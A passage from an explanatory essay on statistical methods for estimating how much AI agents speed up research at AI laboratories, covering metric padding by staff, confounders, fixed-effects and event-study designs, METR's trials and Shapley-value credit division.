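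Separation can't remove informal rewards. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write, and that the count rose simply because they were using AI. But merged code is one of the most visible things an engineer produces. Colleagues notice who merges a lot of it, and Anthropic publicises the total. Meta's leaderboard offered titles and Amazon's offered badges, and people wasted computing power on both. Merged code has to pass a review, which makes it harder to pad than running time. None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic pads their merged code, but the absence of a bonus is weak evidence that they don't.

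Padding takes more work when there are several measures and each requires a different trick. Someone can raise agent running time by doing nothing, but raising the number of valid experiments that still stand after 90 days takes either real work or a lot of deceit. Amazon has moved in this direction with "normalised deployments", which track engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, rather than raw token counts. Adding more measures doesn't always help, though. Meta's performance system tracked hundreds, and employees still fixated on tokens.

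A company could also change its metric without announcing it, so that staff have no time to game the new one. But the company could then no longer compare one year with the next, and staff would become suspicious. European law also generally requires employers to tell staff what they monitor. The company could instead publish the full list of what it records and choose at random which records to audit each month, so that staff would know the rules but not which records they could pad undetected.

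Auditing how staff use AI reveals problems that usage totals don't show. According to Gergely, anyone who opened the prompts of Meta's top-ranked users could see that the work was throwaway. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the heaviest users what they are doing. The company also automatically cuts off anyone whose spending spikes within a day until they confirm that it was deliberate, which has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's systems. Shopify renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

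Checking only the heaviest users would miss the people at Salesforce who aim just above average. A random sample avoids this, and it should be drawn from agent-hours instead of sessions, since one idle session can last all night. If reviewers judge 30 of 200 randomly chosen agent-hours unnecessary, the estimate for the whole laboratory is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. The laboratory could then reduce a logged total of 1,000 agent-workdays to roughly 850. It couldn't apply the same discount to each researcher, because A padded far more than D. Reviewers also have to distinguish padding from honest failure, or researchers will avoid experiments that might look wasteful.

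## Correcting for who uses AI most

Even if auditors removed padded hours from the invented laboratory's log and invalid experiments from its tracker, the people who use agents most would still differ from their colleagues in other ways. In July the 20 heavy users completed 12 experiments each, and the 20 light users completed 6 each. Some or all of that gap might have existed even if nobody had used AI. To measure AI's contribution, an analyst has to estimate how many experiments the heavy users would have completed without it, because no record contains that number.

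### Why heavy users may do more anyway

A confounder is something that raises both AI use and research output, making one look like the cause of the other. Ability is the most obvious candidate, since skilled people may adopt new tools sooner and would get more done anyway. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Before the early adopters had used any of the AI tools in the logs, their output was nearly two standard deviations higher than other developers' output. If output followed a bell curve, a typical early adopter would have been ahead of about 97% of those other developers.

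Seniority and team are also associated with AI use. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Engineers one grade above the middle had 22% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI, a coding agent, than those in the middle grade, while the two junior grades had 13–14% lower odds. The difference was much larger for colleagues' use: the odds were about three times as high for engineers if more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had recently used the tool. If such a group is productive for some other reason, such as good infrastructure, its AI use will look more effective than it is.

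The stage of a project can have a similar effect. A young project has many quick experiments to run and little old code to cause problems for an agent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who moves to a new project may therefore use agents more and finish more experiments partly because of the move.

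Compute also affects both AI use and research results, because a researcher with few chips can run few experiments and so has little for an agent to launch. Task choice matters too, since people give agents the tasks that agents do well. If a researcher hands ten routine experiments to an agent and does two difficult ones by hand, the agent's experiments will finish much faster on average, but they might have been quicker even if done by hand.

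Heavy AI use can also be a result of high output rather than its cause. Someone with 14 experiments to finish this month will launch more agents than someone with 4. He and colleagues grouped adopters by how heavily they used AI after adopting it. By the ninth month, the top quarter were producing about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users had gained nothing. He and colleagues treat this comparison as purely descriptive, because high output could have caused the heavy use. METR's survey of technical workers has a similar problem. People who used AI more also reported larger gains, but those who benefit most from a tool have the most reason to keep using it.

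Some of the correlation between AI use and experiments arises because launching an experiment with an agent is itself recorded as AI use. Suppose agents launch half of each researcher's experiments, and each launch opens one session. A researcher with 4 experiments logs 2 sessions, and a researcher with 14 logs 7. Sessions and experiments are then perfectly correlated, even if the agents saved no time. To correct for this, the laboratory can leave out sessions that only launched an experiment, or compare this month's experiments with last month's AI use. He et al. rely on AI use from earlier months for this reason, but acknowledge that higher output could still be driving use.

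The date of adoption can have the same flaw. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) dates adoption in open-source projects from the first pull request that an agent generated. The month of adoption therefore always has at least one pull request, while the month before may have none. Dating adoption from the first login would be safer.

### Comparing people with similar compute budgets

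Compute is the largest known confounder in the invented laboratory. In July's joined table, heavy users completed 14 experiments each to light users' 12 with large budgets, and 6 to 4 with small ones. Half of the 40 researchers have each size of budget, so the analyst gives the two comparisons equal weight:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 14+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 6}{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 12+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4}=\frac{10}{8}=1.25$$

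The raw ratio of 2.0 falls to 1.25. Rechecking had found that 15% of heavy users' experiments and 8% of light users' were invalid. If those rates apply to both sizes of budget, removing the invalid experiments gives

$$1.25\times\frac{0.85}{0.92}\approx 1.15$$

The correction reduces an apparent doubling to a gain of about 15%. If experiments occur at random at each group's underlying rate, the 95% interval for the corrected ratio runs from about 0.9 to 1.5, so one month of data from 40 people can't establish that agents helped.

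### When compute is part of AI's effect

This correction assumes that compute budgets were set before AI use could affect them. Suppose all 40 researchers began the year with equal budgets, and in spring the laboratory gave more chips to those with the most promising results. If agents helped the heavy users get those results, compute is a mediator, a step through which AI use affects research results. Adjusting for compute then removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

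In the July figures, heavy users complete six more experiments on average than light users. With the same compute budget, whether large or small, they complete two more. The other four come from differences in budget. A large budget adds eight experiments, and 75% of heavy users have one compared with 25% of light users, which gives 0.5 × 8 = 4. Assuming compute is the only thing that needs correcting, AI accounts for two of the six experiments if it had no influence on budgets, four if AI use led to half of the heavy users' additional large budgets, and all six if it led to all of them.

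The laboratory as a whole would gain less than six per heavy user, because it can't give one researcher more chips without taking them from another or buying them. The extra compute is a benefit to a researcher deciding whether agents are worth learning, but someone estimating how much agents speed up the laboratory should mostly ignore it, unless the chips went to people who use them better.

Adjusting for a mediator such as budget can also cause a less obvious error. A light user who won a large budget in spring did so without much help from agents, and so is probably unusually able. Comparing heavy users with such people would make AI look less useful than it is. The July table includes only five of them.

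Whether to adjust for a difference depends largely on when it arose. The analyst should adjust for the budget each person had before starting to use agents, but not for later changes. He et al. apply the same rule to code. Developers who adopted AI wrote larger pull requests that took longer to review, and the analysis does not adjust for those changes because they are part of the effect of adoption.

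### Matching

Comparing people with similar budgets is a simple form of matching. A fuller version pairs each of $n$ heavy users with a light user who has a similar budget, seniority, team and earlier output, and averages the differences:

$$\text{estimated effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-y_{m(i)}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the output of heavy user $i$, and $y_{m(i)}$ is that of their match. The method assumes that the two people in a pair don't differ in anything else that affects both AI use and output. Most of the invented laboratory's heavy users would have no exact match, because two budget sizes, three seniority levels and eight teams make 48 combinations for 40 people. The laboratory could instead match on the previous year's output, which partly reflects ability, seniority and team.

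*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, enough to pair each AI adopter with someone who had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. Because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately, the study took each match from the same week one year earlier. It estimated that adopting code completion and two successive kinds of coding agent raised commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Research milestones show the same pattern, with early counts rising more than late ones.

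A frontier developer may have no non-users left, so it could draw a control group from the past. But the estimate could then include the effects of anything else that changed over the year, such as faster chips. As in the Cursor study, matching on past activity also can't account for people who adopt AI just before a big project.

### Comparing people with their own past

Analysts can control for many differences between people by comparing each person's output before and after they start using AI. The difference-in-differences method, which the Cursor study applied to whole projects, also works for individuals. If a researcher goes from 10 experiments a month to 14 after starting to use agents, while a colleague without them goes from 4 to 6, the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 experiments a month.

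AI users need to be compared with colleagues who don't use AI because output can rise for everyone. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of developers' logs, found that both AI users and non-users typed more characters over time. Anyone who compared only the AI users before and after adoption would have attributed their whole increase to AI.

With many people and months, analysts fit a fixed-effects model:

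$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\beta D_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

The output of person $i$ in month $t$ is $y_{it}$, and $D_{it}$ is that person's AI use. The term $\alpha_i$ covers everything about the person that stays the same, such as education, and $\lambda_t$ covers everything that affects all staff equally in that month. The estimate of interest is $\beta$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. Subtracting one month from another removes $\alpha_i$, so the analyst never has to measure ability:

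$$\Delta y_{it}=\Delta\lambda_t+\beta\,\Delta D_{it}+\Delta\varepsilon_{it}$$

*What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) used this method before coding agents existed. It combined logs with surveys that 2,139 engineers answered twice, nine months apart, and tested whether 39 factors affected how productive the engineers felt. Sixteen factors passed, including satisfaction with the quality of a project's code, the stability of priorities, and technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in old code. The test was lenient, since about four of the 39 would pass by chance even if none had any effect, but several of the strongest results, including code quality, easily met a much stricter threshold.

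Cheng and colleagues point out that the main weakness of this method is that it cannot correct for changes that affect one person and not others. Their example is an engineer who gains a mentor between the two surveys. In a frontier laboratory, an example might be a researcher who gets a bigger compute budget and starts using more agents in the same month.

Cheng and colleagues also used data on 3,389 engineers to test whether a change in satisfaction with code quality preceded a change in productivity, or the reverse. Moving from very dissatisfied to very satisfied was associated with 10% less active coding time per change, and they found no evidence that productivity improved quality. But they measured the change in quality from the third quarter of 2018 to the second quarter of 2019, and the change in productivity from the same starting point to the third quarter of 2019. Much of the change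 in productivity could have happened at the same time as the change in quality.

A laboratory with monthly logs could check whether a rise in a researcher's agent use in May is followed by more experiments in June, and whether a rise in experiments in May is followed by more agent use in June. If only the second pattern appears, busy researchers are probably just launching more agents. Even if the first pattern is clear, agent use may not have caused the extra experiments, since a researcher who knows in May that chips will arrive in June may set up agents in advance.

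Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared the same Microsoft engineers across weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used a command-line agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used one on at least five days. Some of this difference must come from attendance, because an engineer who takes two days off will probably merge less and is unlikely to use an agent on five days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also warn that engineers may do easier tasks in weeks of heavy use, and they treat the pattern as an association. They note that an earlier study with the same design controlled for effort and still found gains.

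### Following people from the month they adopt

An event study lines people up by the month they started using AI, whatever the calendar date, and estimates a separate effect for each month before and after:

$$\log y_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\sum_{k\neq -1}\beta_k\,\mathbf{1}[t-a_i=k]+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Person $i$ adopts AI in month $a_i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when that person is $k$ months past adoption and 0 otherwise. The month before adoption is the baseline. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, adopters' output would have changed in the same way as the comparison group's. Values of $\beta_k$ near zero before adoption support this assumption. If output was already rising, the later gain may just continue that trend. Even if it wasn't, a researcher may have adopted agents just as an exciting new project began, and the project could explain the gain.

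He and colleagues used this kind of design at a company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Output per active developer had doubled by April 2026, but the share of the rise attributed to AI depends heavily on the comparison used.

| What He and colleagues compared | Estimated rise in pull requests |
|---|---|
| The average developer in April 2026 with the average in early 2025 | 109% |
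| Each developer with their own past, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 81% |
| The same, but relative to colleagues in the same month | 46% |
| Average gain after adoption, relative only to colleagues who hadn't yet adopted | 14–18% |

The preferred estimate is 46%. The lowest two estimates, which are averages over the whole period after adoption, aren't clearly different from zero. They come from newer methods that fix a known problem with staggered adoption. Suppose an early adopter is still improving by one experiment a month when a colleague starts using agents and immediately completes three more. A simple comparison shows a gain of only two experiments, because it treats the early adopter's continuing improvement as a general trend. The newer methods therefore compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet.

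He and colleagues argue that these methods understate AI's effect here because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. A sceptic could answer that the period does explain some of the rise, because the whole company was chasing a target. The evidence against simple padding is fairly good. Splitting work into more pull requests would have made them smaller, but the median grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

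A second estimate comes from a study of Microsoft's engineers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared people who used a command-line agent in the week of 5 January 2026 with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of non-adopters whose output had tracked theirs over the previous 461 days. The adopters merged 24% more than the control predicted they would have without the tools, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be chance. In the Cursor study, by contrast, the gain in code output had disappeared after two months.

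The non-adopters at Microsoft still had other AI tools, including code completion and an agent in their code editor. The 24% is therefore the benefit of adding one more kind of AI tool, and AI's total contribution could be larger. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that they work for Microsoft and that it sells such tools.

### Looking for effects that shouldn't exist

An analyst can test any of these methods by applying it where AI can't have had an effect. If the method finds one anyway, something else is producing it. Murphy-Hill et al. pretended that the January rollout had happened on 6 October 2025 and estimated an effect of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. This is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough that there could still have been an existing drift of several per cent. Demirer et al. repeated their analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. He et al. pretended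 that a model had been released in August 2025, and the estimated effect was about as large as those of the real releases. None of these effects was clearly different from zero, so the data can't show whether a new model helped AI users more than non-users.

For the invented laboratory, the most useful check is to compare heavy and light users' output from before it had agents. Suppose July's heavy users had already completed 1.2 times as many experiments as light users with the same compute. Most of the difference behind the 1.25 ratio would then predate the agents, leaving a ratio of 1.25/1.2, or about 1.04, to attribute to AI. This assumes that whatever set the heavy users apart then matters equally now. A present-day measure, such as the number of job interviews each person conducts, is less useful because agents might free up time for it.

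### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No correction covers traits that nobody recorded, but an analyst can calculate how powerful such a trait would need to be. Suppose it multiplies output by $g$, and that a share $p_1$ of heavy users and $p_0$ of light users have it. Even if AI did nothing, the ratio between the groups would be

$$R=\frac{1+p_1(g-1)}{1+p_0(g-1)}$$

If 12 of the 20 heavy users and 4 of the 20 light users are unusually persistent, and persistence raises output by half, then $R$ = 1.3/1.1 = 1.18, which is enough to explain all of the laboratory's corrected ratio of 1.15. With the same shares, persistence would have to multiply output by six to explain the raw ratio of 2.0.

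The formula assumes that the trait has the same effect in both groups and is unrelated to what the analyst has already adjusted for. The analyst must judge whether a given strength is plausible, and can use known confounders as a guide. Among light users, a large compute budget triples output, and 75% of heavy users have one, compared with 25% of light users, which gives $R$ = 1.67. A hidden trait much weaker than compute could therefore account for the remaining 15%.

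### METR's trials

Random assignment is the stronger design because it tends to balance the groups, even on traits nobody recorded. However, Chan and colleagues warn companies that randomised comparisons take significantly more effort than surveys or standard tests.

The best-known trial of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR's researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each. Listing tasks before the flip meant that nobody could inflate the results by splitting one task into several. The quantity of interest was the change in time:

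$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}}-1$$

Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had increased their time by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Becker and colleagues stress that the result doesn't mean AI was useless elsewhere, because these developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the 19% slowdown is less likely to hold today than the finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

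METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up.

The comparison failed largely because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. Another never finished a task that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. The time measurements also became unreliable because developers worked on other things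 while their agents ran.

Withheld tasks can badly distort the result. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, five take 9 hours each and five take 2, so AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, a 45% saving. If the developer withholds four of the quick tasks, the remaining six take 47 hours instead of 60, and the measured saving is only 22%. METR therefore regards its own estimate as probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates a speed-up of about 20% instead of METR's overall 6%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large effects.

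METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". Assigning people instead of tasks would stop developers from holding back selected tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part. Resistance would probably be stronger still at a frontier AI company. OpenAI, for example, reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day. A company running such a trial would also have to accept slower research during the trial.

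### Changes that hit everyone at once

A sudden event can mislead an analysis of usage logs. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra-class models in August 2026, the chips allocated to them fell by 59.2% in a week, but a 17.2% rise in chips for other models made up most of the loss. The company's figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much compute as Astra and that total compute fell by only about 2%, so the week would look almost normal in the company's totals.

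The monthly term $\lambda_t$ removes a shock only if it affects everyone equally, and this one didn't. Suppose the invented laboratory restricts its largest model in the same way. The 20 researchers who work on it include 15 heavy AI users, and each completes four fewer experiments that month. The other 20 include 5 heavy users, and each completes one more. Heavy users' output falls by 2.75 experiments on average and light users' by 0.25, so using agents appears to reduce output by 2.5 experiments a month, even though heavy and light users' output changed by the same amount within each group. The analyst can avoid the error by giving each team its own monthly term, which requires a record of who worked on which model and when.

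If the restrictions also stop researchers from using the largest model as a coding agent, AI help and compute fall together, and including a term for each team in the regression won't separate their effects. An outage that cuts off some researchers' agents but not their compute would be much more informative, if it lasted long enough to affect completed experiments.

When a laboratory gives all its researchers a better agent on the same day, everyone may speed up together, and the monthly term absorbs that gain, so it isn't counted as an effect of AI. He and colleagues faced this problem at their company, where only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last model release they studied. Comparing heavy users with light users, however carefully, estimates what a researcher gains by using agents more than colleagues do, and leaves out any gain from AI that they all share.

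## Dividing credit for a single research result

An analyst can also start from one improvement and work backwards. Suppose experiment 412's new data ordering goes into the invented laboratory's June core training run and cuts the compute the run needs by 12%. The joined records show that researcher 17 had the idea, that agents wrote most of the scripts and that the tests ran on the laboratory's chips, but not how many of the 12 percentage points to credit to each.

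That depends on what each combination of the three would have achieved. The yields below are invented.

| Who and what took part | Gain |
|---|---|
| Researcher, AI and compute | 12 |
| Researcher and compute | 6 |
| AI and compute | 2 |
| Any other combination | 0 |

Researcher 17, working by hand, would have found a cruder ordering worth 6 units. Agents using the chips without the researcher would have found one worth 2 units. Without compute, nobody can test an ordering or train a model on it.

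### Four rules for the same 12 units

The simplest rule gives all the credit to the last contributor, as Git's blame command does for lines of code. If an agent merged the final version of the ordering script, AI gets all 12 units, but if researcher 17 then corrected one setting, the researcher gets them all instead. The rule needs hardly any data, but it rewards making the last change, and staff who know about it can make sure that change is theirs.

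Another option is to divide the gain in proportion to time, lines of code or tokens. Suppose researcher 17 spent 30 hours on the project and agents ran for 90. AI gets 75% of the credit by time. If agents wrote 900 of the 1,000 lines, AI gets 90% by lines, and it would probably get nearly all the credit by tokens written, because people type so little. Compute gets nothing under any of these measures. If the analyst also counts the 2,880 hours that the chips ran, compute gets 96%, agents 3% and the researcher 1%. The split therefore depends on what the analyst chooses to count, and counting time gives an hour spent having the idea the same weight as an hour spent waiting for a test.

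Real projects can be just as lopsided. Anthropic reports that its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. If people spent 20 hours on this (an invented figure), dividing credit by time would give them about 2%, even though the agents would have had no target without the rubric.

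A third rule credits each contributor with the gain the laboratory would have lost without it. Without the researcher, the gain falls from 12 to 2, a loss of 10. Without AI it falls to 6, a loss of 6, and without compute it falls to zero, a loss of 12. These losses add up to 28, more than twice the actual gain, because some units of gain need two or three contributors at once, and the rule counts each of those units once for every contributor it needs.

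The loss rule can also give too little credit. If the researcher and the agents could each have found the full 12-unit ordering without the other, removing either one would cause no loss. The rule would then give both zero credit, even though at least one of them must have produced the result.

Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoid both problems. To calculate them, the analyst imagines the contributors joining one at a time, notes how much each adds, and averages each contributor's additions over every possible order.

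| Order of joining | Researcher adds | AI adds | Compute adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, AI, compute | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Researcher, compute, AI | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| AI, researcher, compute | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| AI, compute, researcher | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Compute, researcher, AI | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Compute, AI, researcher | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4.33** | **2.33** | **5.33** |

In general, with $n$ contributors forming the set $N$, and $v(S)$ the gain that a group $S$ could achieve,

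$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before contributor $i$. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total gain, contributors who add the same amount to every group get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares can be summed over separate results.

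| Rule | Researcher | AI | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last contributor (an agent) | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Working time, chips excluded | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Loss without each | 10 | 6 | 12 | 28 |
| Shapley values | 4.33 | 2.33 | 5.33 | 12 |

So the laboratory could correctly say either that half the gain depended on AI (6 of 12 units) or that AI's share was 19% (2.33 of 12). Looser descriptions are even more ambiguous. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement in November 2026 as a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities, a description that could fit either 50% or 19%.

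The main objection to Shapley values here is that they treat all six orders as equally likely. AI joins last in only two of them, but it did join last in this laboratory, which had researchers and chips for years before it had useful agents. The order is therefore known, and in that order agents added 6. The reply is that AI's late arrival is an accident of history, and a fair division shouldn't depend on it. Both arguments seem right insofar as the objection is about what agents added and the reply is about how to divide credit fairly.

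### AI contributions that companies have traced

The best-known traced case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automated evaluators score them, and the system builds on the most promising ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This sped up one of Gemini's kernels (small programs that run heavily used calculations on a chip) by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

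The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5.3% of training time, since running that part 1.23 times as fast would save 1% of the total. The 1% is the figure to divide, because it measures the time saved across the whole training run.

Even in this unusually clear case, the published figures cover only what people, AI and compute achieved together. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the engineering time for this kind of work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This suggests experts could have found something similar themselves, so AI may have contributed partly by saving them time. People also chose the target. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for "critical pieces that can be accelerated".

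OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) describes a similar case, though it mostly concerns running models rather than training them. It says that GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote production kernels and that the kernel work as a whole cut serving costs by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a smaller model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main one to check. It launched and monitored the draft model's training and stepped in when hardware failed. The resulting changes made token generation over 15% more efficient.

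OpenAI describes much of this work as autonomous. Before the kernel project, though, its staff had trained GPT‑5.6 to write kernels well in two programming languages the company maintains, and had invested heavily in tools for checking the results. An analyst who counts only the people active during the project would give that earlier work no credit.

The choice of baseline also affects how much credit AI gets. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported that Codex had studied weeks of production traffic and written new rules for splitting up requests, which raised token generation speeds by over 20%. The old method used a fixed number of chunks. An engineer given a week might have captured some of the gain with a simpler rule, in which case AI's contribution under the loss rule would be only the remainder.

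At Meta, the baseline makes an even larger difference. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system whose kernels, used in training and serving the company's advertising models, run 1.2 to 17 times as fast as the standard PyTorch versions. The paper also reports that they are competitive with kernels experts wrote by hand, and that development took hours instead of weeks. Without AI, Meta would have lost a few weeks of an expert's time if it had assigned one to the work, or the whole speed-up if it had kept the PyTorch version.

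### Estimating what would have happened

A laboratory observes only the combination it used. In the worked example, it therefore knows the 12 but has to estimate the 6 and the 2. There are three reasonable ways to do this.

The most direct method is a replay. The laboratory restores the code and data from before the project and asks a researcher who doesn't know the answer to work on the same question without agents. Such a person is hard to find in a company where colleagues talk to one another, and just hearing that a better ordering exists reveals much of the answer. Results also vary by luck. If three replays yield 0, 6 and 12 units, the average is 6, but its standard error is about 3.5, so AI's loss figure could easily be 3 or 9.

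Replays without the researcher are much easier, because agents can start from an old copy of the code as often as the laboratory likes. Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, tried a version of this with an app that one of his best engineers had partly rewritten to fix a fault. According to OpenAI, he gave models the broken code to see whether they could produce the same kind of rewrite, and GPT‑5.5 could but GPT‑5.4 couldn't. This is one customer's story in a product announcement, but it shows how quickly AI's results without the expert can change.

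Replayed agents may have seen the answer in training. METR raises this problem for the public contest to train a small language model quickly. Starting an agent from the latest record stops it from copying later versions of the code, but it may still have learned related ideas from published papers.

A fair replay also has to hold compute constant. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement, after about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. To separate the agents' skill from the effect of all those runs, someone would have to give people the same 14,000 hours of chip time and long enough to use it.

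Expert judgement takes far less effort than a replay. The laboratory can ask several researchers from outside the project to give a range for what one person would have achieved by hand in the same period. If $x$ is the yield of the researcher and compute without AI, AI's loss figure is $12-x$ and its Shapley value is $(26-2x)/6$.

| Experts' estimate of $x$ | AI's loss figure, as a share of 12 | AI's Shapley share |
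|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 28% |
| 6 | 50% | 19% |
| 9 | 25% | 11% |

If experts agree only that $x$ lies between 3 and 9, AI's loss figure could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the gain. They may find it even harder to judge what agents would achieve alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No" on early evidence, which suggests that agents alone would still achieve little on whole projects, though an agent might do well alone on a narrow one.

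The last method is to compare the project with similar ones from before the laboratory had agents. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that the agent helped find better rules for what a computer should discard from its cache, a small store of quickly accessible data. It says this took two days, when it had previously taken people months of concerted effort. But people who return to an old problem usually know more about it than those who first tackled it, and may already have a good test for solutions. Companies also probably publish their most flattering comparisons. A laboratory that uses this method should choose the past projects before it knows how long the new one took.

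### Earlier contributors and shared tools

The analyst chose to count three contributors in the worked example. Suppose instead that the idea came from researcher 17 but researcher 31 turned it into something that worked, and neither could have done it without the other. With the same yields, each researcher has a Shapley value of 3. The researchers' combined share rises from 36% to 50%, while AI's falls from 19% to 17% and compute's from 44% to 33%. The shares change even though everyone did the same work, so a laboratory that wants comparable shares has to settle its list of contributors in advance.

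Many improvements also depend on people who never worked at the company. METR traced all 77 records in the contest to their sources. Ideas that contributors imported directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas they adapted from existing work sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented for the contest by another 1.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total speedup are calculated on a logarithmic scale, and come to about 55%, 32% and 14%. One record gained 30% largely by switching to a newly released PyTorch tool, and it credits the contributor who adopted the tool but not the people who built it.

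An estimate of a laboratory's speed-up from AI should not credit outside inventors, because their papers would have existed with or without the laboratory's agents. It should also leave out anything else that would have been the same in every scenario being compared. The analyst should still label each accepted change as imported, adapted or invented, because if agents mostly help the laboratory import ideas sooner, the gain may shrink once it has caught up with published research.

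Credit for shared infrastructure is harder to assign because it contributes a little to every result. Suppose the invented laboratory's infrastructure team builds a tool that saves half a day on each of 300 experiments. The laboratory saves 150 days, but an analyst who studies one result at a time may well ignore the half day saved. If the tool were essential, an analyst using the loss rule would overcredit it by assigning it the full gain from every result. The laboratory should evaluate such tools across all the projects that use them.

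The logs also omit informal contributions, including much of the work of using AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, found that subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring would lead it to valid solutions. Google DeepMind's team says it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. The difference may come from familiarity with the system or the choice of problems. An analyst can't tell from the agent's running time how much human preparation a result needed. The form that records who proposed an idea could also have a field for this preparation.

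Records can also omit failed attempts. Fortune (2026) describes how the researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent running for two days on a small model's training code. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Counting only the compute for the 20 successes would greatly understate how much the method needed to achieve that gain, since nobody knew beforehand which of the 700 would work. METR notes that for the four contest records that credit an AI system, nobody disclosed how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

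### Results that would have come later anyway

Many ideas in AI research occur to several people at about the same time. If somebody else would have found the new data ordering three months later, AI contributed three months' use of it rather than the ordering itself.

The effect of getting a result earlier depends on when training runs start. Suppose the invented laboratory starts core training runs in June and December, and agents bring the ordering forward by three months. If it is ready in March instead of June and would make the June run either way, the laboratory's models gain nothing from the earlier date. If it is ready in May instead of August, it goes into the June run instead of December's, and the models benefit six months earlier. An average over many results will smooth out these differences, but credit for a single result can depend on whether it narrowly met a deadline.

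The analyst therefore needs to estimate when the result would have arrived without AI. It helps to know how long people had already overlooked it. Station, one of the AI systems in the contest, discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting. People had missed this bug for months and might have missed it for many more. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve sped up one widely used kernel by as much as 32.5% by optimizing low-level chip instructions that engineers don't usually modify. Without AI, that gain might not have come for years, whereas experts could probably have matched the 23% kernel speedup within weeks.

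### How science records contributions

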